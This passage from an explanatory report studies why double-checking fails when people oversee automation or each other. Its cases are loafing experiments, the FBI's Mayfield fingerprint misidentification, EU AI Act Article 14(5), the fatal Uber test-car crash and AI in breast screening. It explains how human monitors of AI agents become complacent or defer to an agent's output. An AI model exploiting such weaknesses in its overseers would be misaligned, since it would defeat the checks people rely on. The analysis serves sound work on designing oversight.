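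In one experiment, the second inspector saw nothing from the first. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that Cymek had scripted but presented as the first inspector's. For the first three quarters of the session, the marks showed every target correctly. In the last quarter, they showed none of the nine targets, as if a reliable colleague had grown tired. The analysis covered 60 people in the experiment without marks and 57 in the one with them.

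| | Blind: targets found, out of 9 per quarter | Marks visible: targets found, out of 9 in the last quarter | Marks visible: seconds spent per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.6 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.9 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.0 |
| Pair | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.0 |

The blind inspectors showed no loafing in either position. Together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for a person working alone. Two independent people who each found 40% would together find about 64%. The pairs did slightly better because their members happened to find a little more individually than the people working alone. The group averages imply a low correlation, roughly 0.07, between the two inspectors' misses. The results show what blind review can achieve under favourable conditions, with two strangers who share no information and have no boss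 in common.

When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. They did not spend significantly less time than people working alone, so this is weaker evidence of loafing than the 2022 result. Part of the gap seems to have arisen because first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their work, searched a little longer than people working alone, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out, and the pairs did about as well with visible marks as without them.

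Cymek suggests that second checkers may have cut their effort so much more in the plant than in the image search because they had other jobs to do at the same time. If so, a busy finance manager is more likely than an idle one to rely on the clerk's verdict, and thin staffing would increase deference as well as hurried mistakes. But the two tasks differed in several other ways, and nobody has yet varied workload alone.

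Visible marks also affected how readily people raised an objection. Second inspectors averaged 0.42 false alarms per session, compared with 1.58 for people working alone and 3.84 for first inspectors. Fewer false alarms would save time in an approval process, but they could also mean that the second person has become reluctant to contradict a colleague. Pairs in both experiments raised more false alarms than individuals, roughly three or four per session compared with one or two.

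The pairs in the visible-marks experiment never worked as teams, which is an important weakness. The second inspectors saw marks scripted by Cymek instead of their supposed partners' marks. The real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, and someone who followed such an unreliable colleague might well have worked harder.

### Checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first inspector with a robot arm called Panda. They asked students to find scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in images of 320 circuit boards. Some students worked alone, while others received boards that Panda appeared to have already inspected and marked. The researchers had staged the inspection and scripted the marks, which were perfect for three quarters of the session and then left out five defects.

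Of those five defects, the students working alone found 4.23 on average and the students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area, and reported trying hard. The researchers think the students working after the robot kept searching in the usual way but paid less attention to what they saw.

This is a problem for any feedback scheme that relies on measuring activity. A company could record how long each approver keeps an invoice open and still not notice that both have stopped reading properly. If the score were based on catching planted faults, it would be harder to score well without reading properly.

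The study had 42 participants and only five opportunities to detect a difference, so it needs repeating. Only one person checked after the robot, so the study could not show whether two people following the same marks would miss the same defects.

### How well the results apply to AI oversight

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or other people from university participant pools, with no training in the job. The Berlin sessions whose length is known lasted between 48 and about 90 minutes. The supposed partners were usually strangers, and neither had any authority over the other. A missed fault harmed nobody. Professional overseers may take more care because the consequences are real, but they also have colleagues they trust and managers they would rather not contradict. In interviews about double-checking medicines, hospital staff described a weaker sense of responsibility,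 checks skipped under time pressure and deference to senior colleagues. The interviews suggest the problem exists outside the laboratory but do not show how large it is.

Lab experiments may also understate loafing because participants know they are being studied. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the Berlin researchers expect motivation to fall much more during long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and want to test this with skilled workers in real workplaces.

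The automation in these experiments was simple compared with a modern AI agent. It displayed a short diagnosis or a mark on an image, and participants could check it against data they knew to be correct. None of the experiments had two people jointly oversee an agent that writes persuasive explanations for its own actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does find that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It also notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. An agent that performs perfectly in its first month may therefore make both overseers less watchful for a long time.

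*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a different way of combining several people with one AI system. A person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person steps in only if they disagree. In the study, combining independent judgments this way was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it saved labour because most cases needed only one person.

The saving comes with more missed faults, which matters when faults are dangerous. Suppose the AI and both people each miss 30% of faults and wrongly object to 5% of good cases, all independently, and the second person decides when the AI and the first person disagree. This arrangement catches about 78% of faults, while two people who could each block a case would catch 91%. But it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of good cases instead of nearly 10%. It might suit routine decisions, where false alarms are a serious problem, better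 than an $80,000 transfer to a new account.

The arrangement also depends on the first person judging each case before seeing the AI's judgment, because if the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the second person never sees the case.

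## The Madrid fingerprint error and the European two-person rule

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. Three FBI examiners concluded that one print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and a court-appointed expert later agreed, but the print came from an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The experts made this mistake even though they had examined the right evidence, unlike the people at Minot, who had skipped the checks that would have shown them the warheads.

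### How four experts came to agree

The error began with a computer search, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*. Terry Green, an FBI fingerprint supervisor, marked features on the Spanish image and searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. Each search returned up to 20 of the most similar prints. One database held Mayfield's prints from a 1985 arrest, when he was a teenager, and his left index finger ranked fourth in its results. Green concluded that it matched and did not go on to compare the crime-scene print with the other results, which was normal practice in his unit.

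While Green was still working, he asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two images side by side, and Wieners said the comparison looked good. FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience who now worked on contract. Massey knew that Green had declared a match, and he confirmed it on 19 March. Wieners then discussed the match with both men and concurred without doing a complete examination of his own. The upper left of the print had clear details that didn't appear on Mayfield's finger, and Wieners later said this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go". He accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch of the bag.

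At least two other examiners in the unit looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One decided the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other did not believe the upper left of the print was a separate touch, and thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Neither had an official role in the case, and no FBI procedure required anyone to record such doubts.

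On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the match, without having asked the Spanish examiners for their reasons. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone the authorities may detain to secure testimony. After his lawyers challenged the fingerprint evidence, prosecutors gave them the names of three outside experts recommended by the FBI laboratory, and the lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, formerly of the San Francisco police crime laboratory. On 19 May Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that Spain had identified Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in detention, and the FBI later apologised to him.

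### Causes and potential causes

The FBI brought in an international panel of seven outside fingerprint experts to explain the mistake. After a two-day meeting in June 2004, the panel concluded, among other things, that knowledge of Green's verdict had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners. The inspector general, who had more time and more documents, reached a different view in the *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. The table sorts the main factors by how the inspector general classed them.

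| Finding | Factors |
|---|---|
| Major cause of the error | Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers were unusually similar |
| | Green read features of Mayfield's print into blurred parts of the crime-scene print |
| | Examiners relied on tiny details, such as pores, in an image too unclear to support them |
| | They explained away too many differences and overrated weak similarities |
| | The laboratory did not properly reconsider after Spain disagreed |
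| Potential cause, without enough evidence that it mattered here | The verifier knew the first examiner's conclusion |
| | Examiners were working on a major terrorism case |
| | The FBI had no objective standard for how much similarity is enough |
| Not a cause | The quality of the digital image |
| | Lack of access to the bag itself |
| | Excessive faith in the computer search |

The inspector general could document how Green read features into the Madrid print because the computer search had left a record. Before seeing Mayfield's print, Green had marked seven features for the search, noting whether a ridge ended or split at each point. Afterwards he changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. The Madrid print turned out to be Daoud's, and comparison with his finger showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of those five. Green charted 15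 matching features for the Spanish police, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. Without those five, the match would have had 10 features, and a supervisor had to approve any match with fewer than 12 in writing. The inspector general doubted that avoiding this review made any difference, because the supervisor would probably have been Wieners.

The disagreement about verification is harder to settle. The inspector general found no sign that Massey's check was hasty. Massey had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, he did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and colleagues said that another examiner's verdict would not sway him. But Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes, so there is very little evidence of how he reached his conclusion. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review. The inspector general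 gave this little weight because Wieners was not the formal verifier, but his review would still have counted as a third approval, even though by his own account it was not independent.

The inspector general gave the most weight to Moses's mistake because Moses had no FBI colleagues to please. Moses was independent of the FBI but knew its conclusion, and he later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His testimony therefore shows that an outsider could make the same error, but not that an outsider unaware of the FBI's conclusion would have made it.

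The print was difficult, but careful examiners could get it right. According to the inspector general, the director of the Spanish police laboratory assigned three teams to re-examine it after a meeting with the FBI in April. They found seven features that seemed to match Mayfield's print and several differences they could not reconcile. They rejected the idea that part of the print came from a separate touch, because the finger's pressure was the same throughout. These teams were not blind either, since they knew that the FBI and their own laboratory disagreed, but knowing this at least gave them reason to expect that either answer might be right.

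What the examiners learned about Mayfield also contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider. By mid-April they knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. They did not know this when they first declared the match, and the inspector general did not consider his religion the main reason they stood by it. But Wieners acknowledged that the examiners might have looked again with more scepticism if Mayfield had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

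### Why a search delivers convincing errors

The inspector general noted that the search system worked as its designers intended, by finding the prints most similar to the one from the bag. The true source's print should be near the top of the list if it is in the database, but otherwise every print on the list belongs to someone else and was chosen for its resemblance. A search of a huge database therefore finds, in the inspector general's words, "those prints most likely to confuse an examiner".

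The larger the database, the greater the chance of a false match. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in a billion fingers that did not leave a crime-scene print resembles it closely enough to fool an expert. If detectives already have a suspect and compare the print with that person's ten fingers, the chance of finding such a lookalike is about 1 in 100 million. If they search a database of 47 million people, or 470 million fingers, the chance that it contains at least one lookalike is 1 − e^(−0.47), or more than a third.

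Ken Smith, a member of the international panel, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated wrong identifications by certified examiners. He told the inspector general that he had seen 25 to 30 of them, and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search. The figure fits the argument, but it would be stronger evidence if Smith had known what share of correct identifications also came from searches.

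The same thing happens whenever people review output that a system has selected for plausibility. Suppose two reviewers who never communicate each accept 5% of poor lookalikes and 70% of close ones. Both will accept a poor lookalike 0.25% of the time and a close one 49% of the time. A search that discards the poor lookalikes leaves them mostly with close ones. If an organisation measures its reviewers' error rates on ordinary cases and multiplies them, it will greatly underestimate how often both accept an error that the search has selected.

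The payment agent from the first section could have this effect too. If it holds back every invoice that doesn't match an order, the frauds that reach the clerk and the manager will have convincing orders behind them. The filter is still useful because it stops many other frauds. But the two approvers need to know that the cases they see are harder than a random sample, and that their agreement is therefore weaker evidence.

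### Information cascades

Reviewers can also agree on an error because they influence one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly. In an information cascade, people who decide in turn start to follow earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence, so later decisions add no information.

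Suppose reviewers decide in turn whether a print matches. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each reviewer's private impression is right 70% of the time. Each reviewer sees the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them, and follows their own impression when the evidence is tied.

The first reviewer reports their own impression. The second does too, because their impression either agrees with the first verdict or ties the evidence at one each, and in a tie they follow their own impression. The first two verdicts therefore reveal two real impressions. If both are "match", the third reviewer knows of two impressions in favour and has at most one against, so they declare a match regardless of what they see. The fourth reviewer learns nothing from that third verdict, so they and everyone after them declare a match for the same reason.

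The first two impressions are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both right with probability 0.49. With probability 0.42 they split, which leaves the evidence even, and the next two reviewers are in the same position as the first two. The chance that the line eventually locks onto the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 + 0.42 × 0.09 + 0.42² × 0.09 + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.42) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

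The table compares this line with a group of the same size whose members judge independently and then take a majority vote.

| Number of reviewers | Chance that the last reviewer in the line is wrong | Chance that an independent majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 15.5% | 2.6% |

A line of reviewers, however long, is thus only slightly more accurate than five independent reviewers, while a large independent majority is almost never wrong. The result also depends on how people break ties in the evidence. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, so the second verdict sometimes just copies the first, and the chance of locking onto the wrong answer rises to about 25%.

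Wieners was roughly in the position of the third reviewer, with two verdicts from people he respected and some doubts of his own. But the model leaves out much of what happened in the laboratory. The examiners could discuss their reasons as well as see one another's verdicts, and the search had picked a candidate likely to mislead them all in the same way. If reviewers' private impressions share the same error, taking the majority of their independent verdicts loses much of its advantage.

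In the model, cascades are also easy to break. Everyone after the second reviewer relies on only two impressions, so a little new public evidence should make people reconsider. The Spanish report was such evidence, yet the FBI did not change its mind. The inspector general attributed this partly to overconfidence in the skill of the laboratory's examiners. The laboratory may have counted three agreeing experts as three separate pieces of evidence, whereas a sensible reviewer in the model would have known that the third added nothing.

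### The FBI's blind verification

Before the Mayfield case, FBI examiners could choose their own verifiers and consult them. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could choose another verifier, and nobody had to record the refusal. This can let many more bad matches through. If each verifier would wrongly confirm 30% of bad matches, and their errors are independent, a supervisor who tries a second verifier after each refusal will get 51% of them confirmed.

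Refusals seem to have been rare. Wieners told the inspector general that he had not had to resolve any disputes between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the verifiers may have caught few of their mistakes.

A review team that the FBI set up after the error proposed blind verification with decoys. The verifier would receive an extra crime-scene print and an extra known print along with the real pair, and up to 10% of the packages would contain no pair that another examiner had declared a match. In the *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the inspector general supported the idea but objected that the team wanted only one blind check per case, before all the others,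 so verifiers would know which check was blind and could relax afterwards. The inspector general recommended instead putting decoys into a small share of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them.

The FBI tried to make decoys but gave up because making them took too long. The inspector general's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), reports that the laboratory instead began to require a blind check whenever a case produced a conclusion about only one print, as Mayfield's had. If the conclusion was a match, the print also needed an ordinary verification. Blind checks covered exclusions and inconclusive results too, so a verifier could not assume that a colleague had found a match.

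Supervisors chose the blind verifier from a different team to reduce the chance that the verifier had overheard anything about the case. They supplied unmarked photographs because images from the search screen would have revealed that the computer had proposed the candidate. Examiners told the inspector general that they couldn't guess the first examiner's conclusion from the package. In direct response to the way Green had revised his own reading, the laboratory also required every examiner to finish and record an analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at anyone's known prints.

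Despite the reform, ordinary verifiers still knew the first examiner's conclusion as of 2011, and examiners who disagreed still had to discuss the case and try to agree. The inspector general had warned that a verifier might be "talked into" a match and had suggested starting again with new examiners. The FBI kept the discussion but added a record of every dispute and a blind check of any match that came out of one.

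The evidence that the reform worked is encouraging but mostly indirect. All the examiners the inspector general interviewed for the follow-up had been in at least a few disagreements and said they felt free to disagree, which suggests that verification had become a more serious check. The FBI also said it had issued no fingerprint report with a known error since 2004. But the Mayfield error was discovered only because another country's police found the right man, so undiscovered errors could exist. Nobody has published a comparison of the laboratory's accuracy before and after the change.

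After the Madrid error, FBI examiners who did not know the original conclusions re-examined 16 matches that colleagues had made from digital images and computer searches. They confirmed all 16, according to the inspector general. This supports those 16 identifications, but the sample is too small to show much about the system's reliability. Even if 17% of such matches were wrong, a sample of 16 would contain no errors about one time in 20.

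Blind verification prevents the first verdict from influencing the verifier, but two similar prints can still mislead them. A blind verifier in 2004 would still have received the print of a man whom a search had picked out of 47 million because his print resembled the bomber's. Convincing decoys would help by showing how often each verifier accepts a close non-match. One of the inspector general's consultants worried that close non-matches are too rare to supply enough decoys, but the search system could probably produce them. An examiner could search for a print whose owner is already known, remove that person from the results, and use the closest remaining prints as decoys.

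### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. Recital 17 defines the term as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the wording reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a seller of compliance software.

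The rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match can most easily lead to someone's arrest or deportation in these fields. The exception depends on such a law, but a government that finds a second reviewer too expensive can try to pass one.

The rule does not apply to anyone yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but lawmakers used the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new date for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and the European Parliament's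 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

It is also unclear whether the rule would cover a fingerprint search like the one in 2004. Recital 17 says that the type of biometric data doesn't matter, and Daoud did not actively take part in his identification. But Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported during the negotiations that "remote" returned to the draft as member states realised the Act would otherwise cover fingerprints. The European Commission's page of examples, *Biometrics*, includes searches for a burglar's face from camera footage but does not mention crime-scene fingerprints.

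The word "separately" matters most for the quality of the check. At a minimum, it seems to require each person to do their own verification, so a manager who only countersigns a colleague's result would not satisfy the rule. But the article does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion. Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the rule, suggests a fairly light procedure. The person operating the system can be one of the two, and it could be enough for the system to log each person's verification automatically.

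On that reading, the FBI's procedure in March 2004 would probably have passed. Green and Massey were both trained and authorised, and each examined the prints and confirmed the match. A stricter reading, in which "separately" means "without knowing the other's verdict", would be closer to the procedure the FBI adopted after its mistake. Regulators could choose the stricter reading in guidance, but the wording does not require it.

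Research on face matching supports the stricter reading. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces matched. The labels shifted their ratings towards that decision by about the same amount whether it was said to come from a person or a computer. Volunteers who saw labels were as good as the others at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they needed less evidence to agree with the label. A second reviewer who examines the faces carefully may therefore still be too ready to confirm the first reviewer's verdict.

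The influence of the computer's decision is harder to remove under Article 14(5), because both reviewers know that the system proposed the match they are checking. The FBI's practice of sending exclusions to blind verifiers suggests a way to reduce this influence. If the queue also includes pairs that the system did not match, a reviewer can't tell from a pair's presence in the queue whether the system matched it.

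Reviewers' competence may matter as much as whether they work blind. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did better by about 20 percentage points. If regulators accept daily experience with a system as the "necessary competence", both reviewers could be much less reliable than their job titles suggest.

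## Uber's test car after the second operator was removed

The FBI strengthened its second check after a mistake, but Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two operators to one. About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars, a Volvo under computer control, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the Volvo, was supposed to be watching the road and ready to brake.

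### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began training in summer 2017, every test car carried two people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes their jobs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The person in the driver's seat watched the road and stayed ready to take over. The "event tagger" in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual.

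Uber and its former staff disagree about whether the second operator had a safety role. A spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the second operator had only taken notes and that safety had always been the driver's responsibility. But the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* gives the second operator wider duties, including identifying abnormal driving, calling out road signs and communicating with the base. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a routine in which the driver ideally named each cyclist, pedestrian and stop sign aloud while the second operator confirmed on the laptop that the system had detected it. A second operator following that routine would soon have noticed that the driver had stopped looking at the road.

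Uber moved from two operators per car to one in September and October 2017, and Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. The company told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars, and that a new dashboard tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do. Some employees told Wired they had heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber says cost was not a factor. The two explanations overlap, since halving the crew lets the same staff run twice as many cars.

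The remaining operator had to watch the road, keep both hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She now also had to record unusual events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that companies typically use a solo driver only with more mature software, and that his colleagues on the training team were "very uneasy" about the change.

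As the software improved, the operator's job became harder in one respect. In March 2017 Uber's cars averaged less than a mile between human interventions on one Tempe loop, according to figures CityLab cites. A former operator there said that later an hour or two could pass without one. The NTSB points to research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, an effect it calls automation complacency. Uber therefore removed the second operator when it was becoming harder for the first to pay attention.

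### The last six seconds

The table combines the car's data with video from a camera that faced the operator, both as the NTSB reports them.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
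| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; treats this as an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Takes the steering wheel |

The system failed to predict Herzberg's path because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and because the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's classification. After each change, it had to start working out her movement again.

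Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave the operator no alert when the delay began. The software could brake at no more than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the Volvo could achieve on that road. If the car was still on course for a collision after the delay, it would brake hard only if braking within that limit would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

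Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Over the whole trip she looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout.

The operator's account of what she was looking at has changed. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet, but its records show no interaction near the time of the crash. *Death By Uber 1*, by the human-factors expert Marc Green, reports her later account that she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages from managers on a second phone. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. If her later account is true, she was doing something close to the removed second operator's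 job of communicating with the base, so the cut in staffing may have contributed directly to her distraction.

### How the other safeguards came to depend on her

The car was equipped with several safeguards besides the operator, including Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. Even so, Uber had not fully replaced the functions it switched off.

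Uber's software was meant to be a further safeguard, but in the emergencies where braking mattered most, it waited for the operator to act and then did not brake hard itself. Her inattention was therefore enough to make both safeguards fail in such emergencies.

Managers could also have reviewed the cabin video. Uber told the NTSB that its spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. One supervisor told Wired that managers had not wanted operators to feel spied on.

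Regular checks need not have taken long. The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. Each supervisor could have watched five minutes of video per operator in about 80 minutes a week. Nobody has established whether Vasquez looked down as often on earlier shifts as she did that night, but if she did, even a short sample would probably have revealed it.

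The staffing cut weakened these checks too. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and a second operator in the car can see a phone much more easily than anyone outside it. Once operators drove alone, reports had to come from the operators themselves or from people who happened to see them. Flavio Beltran, a Tempe operator, told Wired that a colleague in a passing test car saw him photographing the sky. Reports usually triggered the video checks, so removing the second operator probably made video checks less likely.

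Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager above the operators. The head of operations also held that role, despite lacking experience in safety management. Merging the roles meant that the person responsible for running the tests also had to judge whether they were safe enough to run.

### Would a second operator have prevented the death?

The NTSB found that removing the second operator "reduced the safety redundancies that would have minimized the risks" of testing and made Uber's poor supervision more harmful. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Neither finding establishes what a second operator would have done that night.

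A second operator might have been looking at the laptop when Herzberg stepped into the road. Vasquez looked down 34% of the time. If the second operator had independently looked at the laptop half the time, nobody would have been watching the road for 17% of the trip. But the second operator might have had little to type, since Vasquez recorded nothing on the tablet in the last 19 minutes.

The passenger presumably had no brake pedal, so they would have had to spot Herzberg and shout, and Vasquez, who was looking down, would then have had to look up and brake. The NTSB estimated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site, so all of this would have had to happen in roughly that time. The passenger could have seen Herzberg earlier, because the view was already clear when the sensors first detected Herzberg. But drivers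 seldom look outside their lane while following a curve, and it is unclear whether a passenger would do better.

A late warning could still have helped. Raj Rajkumar, who leads research on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab that Herzberg might have lived if the operator had seen her even half a second earlier. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds and the braking that police measured at the site gives this some support. Full braking would have reduced the collision speed from 39 mph to about 30 mph if it had begun half a second before impact, and to about 13 mph if it had begun a full second before. Both figures assume the brakes reached full force at once.

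A colleague might also have kept Vasquez from using her phone at all. The NTSB describes the second operator as both another observer and "a reminder of the vehicle operator's responsibilities". Beltran and Adam Caplinger, whom Uber fired for taking photographs while driving, both told Wired that they would not have taken them with someone else in the car. Caplinger took his on his first day alone. Both men have a reason to blame the policy, but other former operators told CityLab that the second operator had kept drivers alert and watched the pavements for people about to step out.

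This fits poorly with the laboratory finding that people often check less when they have a partner. But the Berlin participants sat behind a partition, whereas a colleague in the next seat could have seen the operator using a phone and reported it. A colleague would also have made a night shift of driving the same loop less boring.

Uber's records can't settle the question. The company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but that period includes both two-operator and single-operator testing, and the published total doesn't separate them. Even a rise in violations would be hard to interpret, because fewer colleagues could report them after the change. A second operator would probably have made the crash less likely, more by discouraging phone use than by spotting Herzberg. A colleague's presence could have had that effect throughout the trip, but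 the colleague would have had only a couple of seconds to shout a warning.

At least one manager had asked for the second operators back before Vasquez's car hit Herzberg. Robbie Miller, who managed operations in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, to complain that drivers in the car division were damaging vehicles nearly every other day. According to Wired, he urged the company to restore two-person crews and said that a much smaller fleet would make an accident significantly less likely.

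### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and later closed its Tempe site. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in front. Shepardson (2019) reported for Reuters that Uber also monitored these two people more strictly. The person in the passenger seat again did the tagging, but was now also explicitly required to watch the road and the driving system. Uber had denied that the earlier second operators had any such duty.

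When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also moved safety and operator training into a department independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars.

The technical changes made the car much less reliant on the operator. Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, Uber removed the one-second delay, and the car would now brake hard even if it could only soften a collision. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This suggests that better software could have prevented the death without a second operator.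 But Uber made all these changes together and tested the car at a much lower speed, so its later testing can't show how much the second operator contributed.

### Legal responsibility

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, and later with her parents and son. The settlements avoided a trial and, as Fortune (2018) noted, a court precedent on who is liable for accidents involving self-driving cars. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who was handling the case for the neighbouring county, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Fortune (2019), but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further.

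A grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. Nobody else faced criminal charges. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation (Hawkins, *Uber driver in first-ever deadly self-driving crash pleads guilty*).

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Green argues that this finding contradicts the agency's own analysis, which describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising a reliable machine. He contends that if inattention is that predictable, the responsibility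 lies more with whoever designed a system that depended on constant attention. Vasquez did break a rule she knew, and most of her colleagues presumably did not stream television on the road. But Uber had been firing operators for phone use for months before the crash, so it knew that some people alone in its cars would stop watching the road.

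## Breast screening when AI takes a reader's place

Replacing a second person with software does not always weaken a check. In a large Swedish breast screening trial, software replaced the second radiologist for more than nine in ten women, and the screening found more cancers than two radiologists working without the software. The software also chose which women would still get two readers, so one system did two jobs that are usually separate.

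### How double reading works

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall those with suspicious images for further tests. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two people read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist before anyone recalls the woman.

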